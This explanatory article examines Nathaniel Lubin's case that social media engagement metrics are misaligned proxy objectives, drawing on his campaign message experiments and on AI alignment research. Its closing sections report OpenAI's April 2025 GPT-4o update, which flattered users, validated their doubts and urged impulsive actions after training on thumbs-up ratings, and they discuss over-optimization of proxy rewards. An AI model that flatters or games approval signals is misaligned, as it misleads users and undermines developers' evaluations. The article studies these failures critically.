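# Nathaniel Lubin's argument that engagement metrics are misaligned optimization targets

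## What Lubin claims about engagement metrics

Nathaniel Lubin, an American digital strategist and writer, argues that social media companies have built their products around the wrong measurements. Their software picks what each person sees next in order to increase clicks, comments and time spent. Lubin holds that software tuned this way drifts from the interests of its users and of society, and that removing bad posts does not stop the drift.

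Lubin worked at winning people's attention before writing about engagement metrics. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute for internet research where Lubin has been a fellow, Lubin ran digital marketing for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign on a budget of more than $112 million and then directed the White House Office of Digital Strategy. Lubin later founded Survey 160, which gathers data for polls, and the Better Internet Initiative, a fellowship for people with large online followings. The Berkman Klein Center's *Social media harm abatement* (2025) describes a more recent proposal by Lubin, Amanda Yarnell and others for a court-enforceable mechanism to assess and reduce the harm social media does, above all to young people.

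### Four terms

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. On TikTok, for example, a recommender system picks which clip plays next. An engagement metric is a measure of use, such as clicks, likes, comments, time spent, days active or the number of people who watched a clip to the end.

Clicks and minutes are easy to count, but hardly anyone wants them for their own sake. They are a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want. Web search is an older example. Searchers want good pages, but software cannot check quality directly, so Google relies on proxies such as incoming links and relevant keywords, as Schneier on Security's *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024) explains. A multibillion-dollar industry then grew to help site owners climb the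 rankings. A link placed to raise a page's ranking is poor evidence that the page is good. Measures tend to stop tracking what they stood for once people make them targets, which is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

### The argument of the 2023 white paper

Lubin makes his case most fully in a June 2023 white paper written with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a researcher on AI and society who was then at Cornell Tech. They do not mention Goodhart, and their case differs in one respect from the search example, where site owners corrupt the measure by buying links. On a social feed, the measure can stay accurate (people really did watch for two hours) while the watching changes the viewers.

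Lubin and Gilbert (2023) write in *Accountability Infrastructure* that technology firms define growth by counts of users and engagement, turn those counts into targets for each product team, and treat the teams that meet them as the part of the business closest to its success. At Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly relied on two numbers to justify any significant change to the News Feed: how many users logged in on at least six days out of seven, and the total of likes plus comments. The first doesn't distinguish people who open Facebook every day out of worry from those who open it for pleasure, and the second counts a furious comment the same as a kind one. Lubin and Gilbert take this example from a 2021 article by the journalist Karen Hao. It concerns a single company, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't prove that the whole industry follows it.

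The companies employ legal, policy and trust-and-safety staff to write rules and deal with abuse, but these staff mostly act after a product team has settled its goal. People who had worked on such teams told Lubin and Gilbert that cleaning up problems without changing the goal was a never-ending job. Lubin and Gilbert also think the big platforms have no precise statement of what a good recommender system for millions of people would do, so the platforms use engagement instead.

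Engagement targets shape what appears in a user's feed. On a video service, users and advertisers upload clips, and the software adds a small selection of all available clips to each viewer's queue. It plays the first clip, measures the viewer's response, and reorders the queue to get the highest predicted score. Lubin and Gilbert say that measures tied directly or indirectly to time spent dominate this scoring. They doubt that TikTok's ranking formula is more sophisticated than Facebook's or Twitter's. They think the app's appeal probably comes from how closely the ranking fits an interface that plays short clips without waiting for a click, but they do not test this explanation.

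Lubin and Gilbert care less about one person's queue than about what happens when a platform runs such queues for a large share of a population. People who make posts adapt to what spreads, and the results include clickbait, lifestyle branding and disinformation, a list drawn from the legal scholar Tim Wu. The audience also changes, as users, especially young ones, compare themselves with the people in their feeds. Some users go deeper into conspiratorial material, and others find new ways to belong or to feel excluded. Lubin and Gilbert present these as mechanisms that other researchers have hypothesized and explored, not as established effects.

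The next step in the argument is conditional. If comparison with others lowers some users' mood, that affects how much they use the product, and the ranking software adjusts to the change in use. If these users scroll more as they feel worse, as happens in compulsive use, the extra scrolling registers as a better score, and the software supplies more of whatever came before it. The harm then increases use, which in turn makes the harm worse.

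Lubin and Gilbert spell out only the case of compulsive use, in which harmed users stay longer. If unhappy users leave instead, engagement falls and the company has a reason to fix the product, so the metric gives users some protection. If the harm has no effect on use, as might be true of a slow loss of trust in other people, engagement figures don't reflect it. The strong form of the claim, that optimizing for engagement makes the harm worse, needs evidence that harmed users stay longer. The white paper presents compulsive use as a possibility and does not estimate how common it is. The weaker form, that a company watching engagement would not notice certain kinds of harm, needs much less evidence because it follows almost directly from what the metric counts.

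Content moderation does not address any of this, because moderators, or software doing the same job, check posts one at a time against written rules. A post that breaks no rule stays up, even if it is the five hundredth of its kind that a user has seen that week. Lubin and Gilbert also complain about capacity. Facebook had 15,000 contract moderators, and the pandemic crippled the operation by forcing them to work from home or stop. More staff would fix the capacity problem, but neither more staff nor better software would fix the problem of judging each post on its own. When Zuckerberg told Congress that AI would deal with disinformation, he was proposing a faster way to judge posts. Lubin and Gilbert still don't want less moderation. Without it, they write, abuse and harassment fill the product, advertisers stay away and users like it less.

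Lubin and Gilbert think the problem goes deeper than advertisers paying for attention. They expect any platform that operates at the scale of a society to push people toward the same effects "without advertising", and even without a concerted effort to monopolize attention. They would therefore let reviewers examine the recommendation software of Netflix, which earns most of its revenue from subscriptions.

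This makes the claim broader but less clear. If size alone distorts what people make and share, engagement metrics are one cause among several, and a platform that replaced them with something better could still do harm. Lubin and Gilbert write only that a platform's size "seems to distort" behavior. They do not compare large platforms that optimize for engagement with large ones that do not, or otherwise establish how much of the harm the metric causes.

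### Acute and structural harm

The contrast between a bad post and a bad system rests on two kinds of harm that Lubin and Gilbert define. Acute harm is injury that one person or system inflicts on another over a short time through a discrete act. Their examples include threats, harassment, pornography and copyright infringement. Structural harm builds up over time as a defined population encounters a series of damaging objects or systems. Their examples are discrimination, damage to mental health and declining belief in institutions. A moderator can read a threatening message and take it down. But if a year of flattering photographs leaves a group of fourteen-year-olds more depressed, no single photograph caused it, so a moderator would have nothing to remove.

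An early version of the distinction appears in Lubin and Gilbert's 2022 conference poster, *Accountability Infrastructure for Recommender Systems*. Their example of structural harm is the Facebook study of emotional contagion, which raised the possibility that the company could shift the moods of huge numbers of people through the feed. The example illustrates the distinction because the study examined the company's choice of what to show, not any user's decision to post something vile.

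Somebody can find an acute harm by reading the post, but finding a structural harm requires comparing groups of people. Lubin and Gilbert (2023) explain in *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* that the best method is a randomized trial. Platforms already run such trials to see whether a new feature raises use. As far as Lubin and Gilbert know, no platform regularly checks what its products do to mental health, and outsiders have too little access to check for themselves. Even a large release of private data might reveal little about these effects. They compare it to giving researchers the results of a drug trial without saying which patients took the drug.

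The diagnosis is therefore partly a claim about ignorance. The white paper concedes that researchers still dispute whether social media causes discrete harms, and it predicts that most products would "quite easily pass" a test for structural harm. That prediction seems to conflict with the paper's more sweeping claims that companies maximize engagement "at all costs" and that the health of users is "inevitably ignored". Both can be true if ignoring health does not always damage it. In that case, the accusation is that companies risk other people's health without checking the outcome, which is a more modest charge than the rhetoric suggests and an easier one to defend.

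The line between the acute and structural categories is not always sharp. Lubin and Gilbert class disinformation as structural, but moderators can and do remove individual false posts. Presumably its repetition and spread make it structural. Harassment, which they list as acute, could be structural for the same reason when thousands of strangers each send one rude message.

### Water, pumps and infection

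Lubin and Gilbert model their approach on the fight against epidemics in the nineteenth century. They compare posts to water, websites and other interfaces to pumps, and unintended feedback loops to the risk of infection. An inspector in such a system would focus less on the posts than on how a platform generates and spreads them.

The central episode is the London cholera outbreak of 1854. Many reformers believed in miasma, the theory that foul air carried disease. The physician John Snow suspected water, and traced the outbreak in Soho to a pump on Broad Street. History News Network's *Want to Understand the Internet?*, an excerpt from an essay that *The Atlantic* published in 2023, recounts that people from across the city fell ill if they drank from the pump, while a nearby brewery with a different water source had no recorded cases. Snow did not know what organism caused cholera. Lubin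 and Gilbert conclude that investigators can find the point at which harm enters a population, and act there, long before anyone understands the mechanism. They think research on platforms has reached roughly Snow's stage.

This part of the comparison works well because it explains why they ask for measurement before theory, and why we should find out whether a feed affects a teenager even if we disagree about exactly how. Other parts fit less well. The water from Broad Street made people ill because of something in it, whereas the white paper attributes structural harm to feedback, "not content itself". If posts are like the water, some of them should be harmful in themselves, which would again be a reason for acting on the posts themselves.

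Victorian officials also had an easier job of counting, because they agreed that fewer people should die and had census figures to work with. The 2022 poster acknowledges that public health had clear definitions and organized data, while platforms operate on a much larger and more opaque scale. Low mood and distrust are harder to define than death, and people disagree about how much of either a company should be held responsible for.

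### The magazine essays

Lubin made the case to general readers in three essays, changing it slightly each time. The earliest, written with Gilbert and published in *MIT Technology Review* on 9 August 2022, treated the problem as pollution. *Social Media is Polluting Society. Content Moderation Alone Won’t Fix the Problem*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where Gilbert was also working, summarizes the argument that even perfectly executed moderation would miss a range of problems that people mistake for moderation problems. It proposes that governments treat social media companies as potential polluters of the social fabric and measure how their choices affect populations, perhaps through a body like the Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration. According to the poster later in 2022, a new agency "may someday be needed", but not until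 data connect structural harms to particular design decisions. The poster thus made measurement a condition for creating an agency, whereas the essay had treated it as part of the agency's work.

*The Atlantic* published the next essay, "We've Been Thinking About the Internet All Wrong", on 21 June 2023, nine days after the white paper. The Berkman Klein Center credits it to Lubin, but its sentences on water, pumps and infection also appear in the white paper, so the ideas are Gilbert's too. The essay adds a criticism of the comparison between the internet and a town square, which makes every problem look like a dispute about who may speak. Lubin compares the internet to city sanitation instead.

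It also makes good use of the Great Stink of 1858, when hot weather and sewage made the Thames so foul that Parliament had its curtains coated in lime. The miasma theory predicted an epidemic, but according to the History News Network excerpt, no major outbreak followed. By analogy, the most repellent posts on social media may be a poor guide to where a platform does its widest damage, though the analogy can't show that this is true.

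Lubin alone wrote the third essay, *What to do about the junkification of the internet*, published in *The Atlantic* on 12 March 2024. Lubin (2024) argues that synthetic content makes the platforms' role more important, since they decide how billions of people experience the web. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, generative AI may widen the gap between what gets views and what gets lost, and may bring more abuse and harm, unless platforms make large changes. The supply of posts is therefore a bigger part of the argument here than in the white paper, where people learn what the feed rewards and make more of it. A program can do the same at very little cost and in any quantity, so a ranking that favors the wrong things would fill up with them sooner.

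Lubin's remedies include two familiar ones, a retreat from the "overwhelming focus on engagement" and the use of public health tools to monitor groups at risk, such as teenagers. Lubin also asks platforms to change their systems to favor human creators, which departs from the approach he and Gilbert presented in 2023. They considered it a strength that their approach never required anyone to judge an individual post. Ranking human work above machine work doesn't require judging what a post says, but somebody still has to inspect each post and decide where it came from.

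## What Lubin's campaign experiments showed about chosen metrics

Before Lubin criticized companies for optimizing their products for a metric, he did similar work for political campaigns. A digital campaign tests several versions of a message and spends its money on the one that scores best, much as a social media feed picks content by measured response. In one set of tests, the messages that scored best also had an effect the campaign did not want.

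### How campaigns pick a winner

The usual test is a small randomized trial, like those used for drugs. A campaign produces a handful of videos, and a testing company recruits people online and randomly assigns each of them to watch either one of the videos or, as a control, something unrelated, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because people were assigned at random, the difference between a group's average answer and the control group's estimates the video's effect. If 52 percent of the people who saw an ad support the candidate, compared with 50 percent of the control group, the ad raised support by about two points. The campaign then buys airtime for the video with the largest gain.

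Someone has to choose the questions in advance, and the test measures only the effects they cover. The choice is easy for a fundraising ad, since the campaign can count the money. Testing an ad meant to change minds requires a survey answer that stands in for a vote weeks or months later.

Obama's 2012 campaign used measured returns to guide its digital marketing. According to *Creating Teams & Companies* on Nathaniel Lubin's website, the digital marketing budget was more than $112 million, about 22 percent of the campaign's media resources and close to a tenth of all its spending. Lubin's team won the right to set several of its own budgets by return on investment. It added more than 7 million addresses to the email list and raised nearly $150 million, and Lubin estimates that optimization saved $30 million. These figures are Lubin's own, and the results they measure are all things the campaign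 wanted.

At the end of 2019 Lubin started Fellow Americans, a nonprofit that made and tested advocacy videos. He believed that even leading experts are bad at guessing what will work, and he also wanted to catch messages that accidentally made people less trusting. In an example from Civis Analytics' *Deliver the right message to the right audience at the right time*, a strategist named McIntosh thought one of the group's pandemic ads was a clear winner. She had Civis, which sells message testing, check her hunch before committing Fellow Americans' media budget.

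### The nurses' videos

From late 2020 into early 2021, Fellow Americans tested videos urging people to take public health warnings seriously, follow official COVID-19 guidance and eventually get vaccinated. Lubin and Gilbert describe these tests near the end of their white paper, saying only that "one of the authors" ran them. That was almost certainly Lubin, since a biography from the nonprofit forum Concordia (2023) names him as the founder of Fellow Americans.

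Each treatment group watched a piece of digital content, generally one that also circulated on social media, while the control group watched something neutral. Many of the videos shifted a statistically significant share of viewers toward the public health measures. The most effective showed health workers, especially nurses, speaking directly to the camera about emergency rooms early in the pandemic and about how people who broke the safety rules had made things worse.

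The same videos tended to lower viewers' scores on measures of social trust. Lubin and Gilbert were not very surprised, because the nurses described fellow citizens who put hospital staff in danger. The group later tested messages that celebrated successes and stressed what people could do to improve things, without dwelling on anyone's failings. These messages also persuaded viewers but did not reduce trust in the same way.

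If the group had asked only about COVID-19, it would have chosen the nurses' videos and never learned about the loss of trust. The later messages suggest that the loss came from how those videos told the story, and that persuasion does not always reduce trust. But Lubin and Gilbert write that the later messages were "still effective", not that they were as effective as the nurses' videos, so those messages may have persuaded fewer people.

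The white paper doesn't give effect sizes, sample sizes or the wording of the trust questions. Viewers answered in a controlled setting, and Lubin and Gilbert strongly expect the effects to fade with time. They wanted to know whether exposure to content has measurable effects, and the tests are reasonable evidence on that question. They did not intend to estimate what such videos do in the real world.

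Lower trust is also not clearly harmful. The nurses truthfully told viewers that some people were ignoring safety rules, and viewers who became warier of strangers may have been reacting sensibly. Lubin and Gilbert think the trade-off was worth making in a pandemic. They worry more about ordinary online content, which may reduce trust without any comparable benefit.

### Twenty-five Super Bowl commercials

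In February 2021 Fellow Americans worked with Swayable, another ad-testing company, to test 25 Super Bowl commercials. Viewers' ratings of a brand's effect on society correlated closely with their intention to buy from it (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Effects on trust varied much more, with some ads raising it and others lowering it. Upbeat ads and ads in which ordinary Americans told their own stories tended to raise trust, much as in the COVID-19 tests. Some measures of trust in institutions stayed flat or fell slightly.

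The 0.87 figure supports few conclusions. Both measures are opinions about a brand, so a viewer who enjoyed the ad would probably rate the brand well on both. Lubin and Gilbert do not claim to know the cause, and they expect the link to be weaker outside the pandemic. Even at face value, the figure suggests that a company can sell more by seeming to do good, which is not much of a conflict between a commercial target and the public interest. The trust results are more relevant to that conflict, but Lubin and Gilbert consider the dataset too small for broad conclusions.

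### What 146 experiments found

None of these tests shows how much a campaign gains by choosing messages this way. If all ads worked about equally well, picking the top scorer would hardly matter. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (*American Political Science Review*, 2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues measured how much ads differ in effectiveness. The article covers 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 ads, for Democratic candidates or against Republican ones, on about half a million people. The researchers analyzed every Swayable experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results.

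Lubin, one of the eight authors, was on the Swayable team that designed and ran the experiments. The team then gave the raw data to four other researchers for independent analysis. Lubin declares a financial interest in Swayable.

Participants watched an ad or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, how favorably they saw the candidate, or both. On a 100-point scale, the average ad moved stated vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. After removing sampling variation, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half the average effect, so an ad 50 percent better or worse than average was not unusual.

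Research assistants coded the ads for features that academics and campaign staff believe matter, such as tone, messenger and emotional appeal. Hardly any of these features reliably predicted an ad's success. A feature worked the same way in every type of election studied in only one of 39 possible cases. Pushier ads raised candidates' favorability more than other ads in both sets of 2020 races, but they didn't have a greater effect on vote choice.

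Testing helped campaigns because nobody could pick the best ads by looking at them. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that paid $15,000 to produce each ad and $2.50 per test participant, assuming that $200 of untested advertising would win one vote. The best strategy was to spend 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on experiments. Testing won about 1,600 extra votes for a campaign with $1 million and about 15,200 for one with $5 million, nearly ten times the gain for five times the money. The researchers conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections.

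The simulations help explain why a campaign would find it hard to stop optimizing, particularly if its opponent has not. The researchers analyzed only vote choice and favorability, so an ad that won votes by making people despise their neighbors would have counted as a success. The simulations therefore do not show that the winning ads harmed anyone.

Even within those limits, a survey answer is a proxy for a vote. The simulations assume that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and election day, and Hewitt and colleagues know of no study that has tested this. The ad that does best in the survey might lose its effect within a week, while a weaker ad's effect lasts. A campaign would then pay to show the wrong ad, although nobody had gamed the measure. The researchers do cite earlier work in which messages that persuaded people in surveys also tended to change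 behavior.

### Following creators for five months

In Lubin's next large study, *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. From August to December 2024, they encouraged most participants to follow five new accounts on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Some got progressive creators who mainly covered politics. Others got creators who usually posted about subjects like food, fashion or comedy and occasionally explained a policy issue from a progressive angle. A placebo group got creators who avoided politics. Two more groups got no creators, and one of these received similar progressive messages by text and email.

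To encourage participants to watch the accounts recommended to them, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about their creators' nonpolitical material. The main results come from this group.

Lubin is the last of the five listed authors, and he had a stake in the material because all 20 of the mostly apolitical creators were fellows of his Better Internet Initiative. It paid them to make around ten nonpartisan educational videos each over a year. The experiment's preregistration, *How Social Media Influencers Shape the Politics of Young Adults* (Chmel, Kim and Marshall 2024), does not list Lubin as an author. He may have contributed more to the program than to the design of the experiment, although the published paper does not specify each author's contributions.

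Participants with the quiz incentive watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator and spent about 10 percent more time on social media. Compared with the placebo group, those assigned either type of progressive creator moved to the left on policy by about 0.1 standard deviations. The incentive also shifted their donations toward liberal causes over conservative ones by around 10 percentage points. People who followed the political creators became several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Chmel and colleagues found no significant effect on turnout or other political participation.

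The two types of progressive creator had broadly similar effects, though 77 percent of the political creators' videos touched on politics, compared with only 20 percent of the mostly apolitical creators' videos. Each political video from a mostly apolitical creator therefore probably had more effect, and participants rated these creators as more trustworthy. A campaign that measured its reach by counting political posts would have missed this. In a comment to *WIRED* quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Most Powerful Politics Influencers Barely Post About Politics* (2025), Lubin concluded that campaigns should treat work with creators as organizing and stop treating it as advertising to buy at the last minute.

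The placebo group's result was the closest to Lubin's argument about feeds. These participants followed accounts with almost no political content, yet they became more conservative than the control group, which had received no encouragement. Chmel and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the quizzes led a fairly liberal group to use social media more when right-leaning content was doing well there. They detected no significant change in the political slant of what participants watched, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, paying people for their attention to harmless accounts had a political side effect, which the researchers could detect only because they included a control group and asked everyone about politics.

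However, a move to the right is not a harm in itself, and the extra viewing came from cash and quizzes, with no change to any ranking software. In the podcast episode *What's Influencing Politics Online?* (DiResta, Lubin and colleagues, 2026), the speakers treat a platform's algorithm and the trusted voices on it as two different layers of influence, and the creators experiment concerns the voices.

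### From campaign tests to feeds

Lubin and Gilbert write that the Fellow Americans tests helped motivate the white paper. How far the tests carry over depends partly on whether choosing messages by one measure makes another worse, which in turn depends on how the two measures are related across the available messages. If more persuasive messages tend to lower trust, with a correlation of −0.5, a winner that scores two standard deviations above average on persuasion would be expected to score one standard deviation below average on trust. Picking from a larger pool would usually make the loss bigger. If persuasion and trust are unrelated, choosing the most persuasive message does not lower trust on average.

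The COVID-19 tests suggest a negative relation among some messages on one subject, while the Super Bowl ads raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others. A winning message can do damage that its test does not measure, but these results don't show how often that happens.

Lubin addressed engagement more directly in an interview for Wonks and War Rooms' *Political Influencers with Nate Lubin* (2024). In an earlier study, he and others had compared how engaging and how persuasive the same content was. At the margins, he said, "The things that were more engaging tended to be less persuasive." Campaigners used to assume that the two went together. Lubin suspects that engaging posts excite people who already agree, while changing a mind takes some friction. He gave no figures and attached many caveats. The finding gives campaigns a good reason not to judge ads by clicks, but it doesn't show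 that engaging posts hurt anyone. If those posts persuade less, a feed that favors them might change fewer minds.

The step from campaign messages to harmful feeds is therefore an inference. Fellow Americans aimed to persuade people, and its participants watched videos the researchers gave them in a controlled test. Staff could review the results and choose a different video, whereas a feed reorders itself automatically after each response. Repetition could turn a small loss of trust into a large one, or viewers could get used to such videos and stop reacting. The tests can't show which would happen, but they do show that looking for such effects is practical. Fellow Americans found the loss of trust because it asked about trust in the same tests it used to find persuasive videos.

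## How the claim compares with proxy objectives in AI

AI developers also find that a system can score well on the measure they chose while doing something they did not want. A developer cannot write "be helpful" into a chatbot, so training rewards something measurable, such as users' approval, and the chatbot may learn to win approval without helping. Preventing such mismatches is a large part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Lubin's complaint about feeds resembles this problem, but other writers have drawn the comparison much more directly than he has.

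### Who draws the parallel

Lubin and Gilbert come closest to a comparison with AI alignment in a short passage on chatbots in their 2023 white paper, which calls for "limits on optimization". They welcome AI models whose makers state the goal first. They contrast Anthropic's Claude, which is presented as optimizing for helpfulness and harmlessness, with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which in their view simply minimizes a static cost function. They hope the next recommender systems will have objectives as precise as Claude's.

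The contrast was too sharp even in 2023, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's judgments of its answers. A company that states its goal still needs a proxy objective, because someone has to turn "helpful" into a score before a model can learn from it. Lubin and Gilbert partly allow for this, since they want outsiders to check generative AI companies' claims.

Gilbert is more closely connected to alignment research than Lubin, through his work at CHAI. He is also the lead author of Reward Reports, and the white paper borrows its method for documenting AI systems that learn from rewards. In these reports, developers record what they are optimizing, how it might fail and what they later change. Lubin and Gilbert would also have them record who made each choice, why, and what effects on people would lead the company to reverse it.

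Lubin's other writing extends his case for oversight to AI but doesn't compare engagement metrics with AI proxy objectives. In a July 2023 article for *Lawfare*, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results* (2023), he argues that access to platforms' experimental results would be a step toward transparency. He adds that people's desire to take part in design decisions will matter more as AI systems spread.

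Vendrov and Nixon made the comparison explicitly in a 2019 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. They write that Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and Twitter optimize numbers that are easy to measure and improve but "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They call the remedy aligning recommender systems.

Vendrov and Nixon recommended work on aligning recommender systems mainly as practice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. Feeds have billions of users and face constant manipulation by powerful organizations, so researchers could quickly learn which methods of capturing what people want fail. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 percent of the alignment problem for AGI, though Vendrov had little confidence in the numbers. They also worried that success with feeds could make people trust methods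 that stop working on more capable systems. In 2021 they added a note accepting that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was weak, but they didn't think their main argument depended on it.

Others have used similar language. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, includes the goals of users, designers and society in the problem. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* refers to Goodhart's law and traces many faults of recommenders, "as is true of AI in general", to a gap between an idea and the way engineers measure it. For instance, early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the story. The language of alignment also appears in a footnote to Lubin and Gilbert's white paper, which cites Jonathan Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020).

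### A worked example

A small calculation shows when a proxy objective is merely weak and when it is harmful. Suppose an item's engagement score is the sum of its value (how glad the user would be afterwards to have watched it) and its compulsion (how strongly it keeps the user watching regardless of value). Across all items on a platform, value has a standard deviation of 1 point and compulsion has one of 2 points. The software picks an item that scores 5 points above average on engagement.

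If value and engagement jointly follow a bell curve, an item with engagement 5 units above average has an expected value above average of 5 times the covariance of value and engagement, divided by the variance of engagement. This expected value depends on how value and compulsion are related.

| | Value and compulsion independent | Correlation of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of value with engagement | 1 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
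| Variance of engagement | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6 |
| Expected value of the chosen item, relative to average | 1 point above | About 0.4 points below |

In the independent case, four of the five extra points come from compulsion, so engagement overstates the benefit, but the user still gains a little. With the negative correlation, the most engaging items tend to be less valuable than average, and selecting harder for engagement lowers the expected value further. An item 10 points above average on engagement would be expected to fall about 0.8 points below average in value.

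The switch comes at a correlation of −0.5, which is the negative of value's standard deviation divided by compulsion's. If value varied more than compulsion from item to item, no correlation could push the expected value below average. Lubin's stronger claim therefore requires compulsion to vary more than value and to be concentrated in the items people value least, so the presence of compulsive material alone is not enough. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would differ between platforms and probably between users.

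The calculation also assumes that the relation stays the same however hard the software optimizes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and a co-author, models a system that has only proxies for its user's goals. According to a summary by Imbue, an AI company that interviewed Hadfield-Menell, the user benefits at first and then loses as the system over-optimizes. A feed could follow that path if early tuning removed spam and later tuning could raise engagement only by encouraging compulsive use. Good early results would then be a poor reason to keep optimizing. The proposed solution is to let users keep updating the proxy goals.

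### Potato chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer an account of where compulsion comes from. They begin with a party guest who has absentmindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach.

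Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts the reflective self's wishes as what the user really wants. Items arrive one after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may take over.

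Suppose each item takes up time worth 1 point to the user and gives 2 points of enjoyment until the user has had enough, which happens after ten items on average. Later items take the same time but give no enjoyment. With no impulsive self, the user watches ten items on average and gains 10 points. If each item has a 50 percent chance of triggering the impulse, the user watches one unwanted item on average and the gain falls to 9 points. At 90 percent, the user watches nine unwanted items on average and the gain is 1 point. At 92 percent, an average visit would leave the user worse off, so the reflective self stops opening the app.

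Until then, the company would have seen sessions get steadily longer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. But long sessions can also be a good sign. A user who wants 18 items and watches one too many also watches 19, but gains 17 points. The company can't use session length alone to distinguish that user from the one who gained a single point.

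The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, not to earn a profit. It still goes wrong because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that more engagement can mean happier users, depending on the content. They recommend that platforms find out which content has this effect, using even a small amount of data beyond ordinary behavior.

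This theoretical model shows how a well-meaning platform could fail, but not how often platforms do. Treating the reflective self's preferences as decisive is also debatable, because someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos might disown it when asked. A critic who replied to Vendrov and Nixon raised a related concern about training recommenders on people's considered judgments. Users might strike out all their "unvirtuous fun", or the software might learn from too few examples and give high scores to something terrible that the examples didn't cover. Considered judgments are still a proxy, though a better one in some respects.

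### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began fully withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

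In the relevant stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, receives scores from several reward signals, and is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks sometimes favor agreeable responses. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

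The checks before release missed the problem. OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users. In such tests it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

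The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training rewarded. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test. Fellow Americans had detected the side effect of its videos by asking about trust, but OpenAI had no comparable measure of sycophancy. The company has since promised to add one, and to block releases based on testers' judgments even when A/B tests look good.

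All of this comes from OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. User ratings are a plausible cause, but the company says only that the changes "may have" contributed, and it published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, since nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

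A thumbs-up also differs from watch time because the user deliberately gives an opinion. The potato-chip problem, in which people do things they don't endorse, therefore doesn't cover every case, since people may sincerely approve of an answer that is bad for them. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if users come to regret being flattered, but less if they never notice.

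### Whose goal does the system miss?

The GPT-4o update went against OpenAI's stated intentions. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A social media company that maximizes engagement, by contrast, mostly gets the result it wants. The Berkman Klein Center's *Better Feeds* (2025) quotes the claim, from a Knight-Georgetown Institute report to which Lubin contributed, that the pursuit of clicks, likes and shares "aligns well with the business interests" of platforms that sell advertising. The software works as the company intends, and the conflict is between the company and the public. Lubin and Gilbert's earlier comparison with pollution fits that conflict better than a comparison with misaligned AI does.

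The difference affects the remedy. Vendrov and Nixon thought recommenders remained unaligned mainly because the research was difficult and its benefits would be shared too widely for any one company to pay for it. They expected companies to invest heavily once someone showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. If they are right, good research could be enough. Lubin and Gilbert think companies could adopt better measurements voluntarily, but they also write that the focus on attention gives companies "little reason" to change. If engagement remains more profitable than the alternatives, companies may not adopt better objectives until regulators require them.

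Real companies don't always fit on one side of this distinction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that pushes compulsion too far eventually loses the user, so even a greedy company can miss its own goal. OpenAI is a business, and it looks at patterns of use when deciding what to release. The polarization researchers Brady and Finkel warn in an opinion article that the AI industry is starting to repeat the history of social media, where Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one sorted by popularity in 2009. If companies come to optimize for time spent with chatbots, the commercial conflict Lubin describes would apply to chatbots too.

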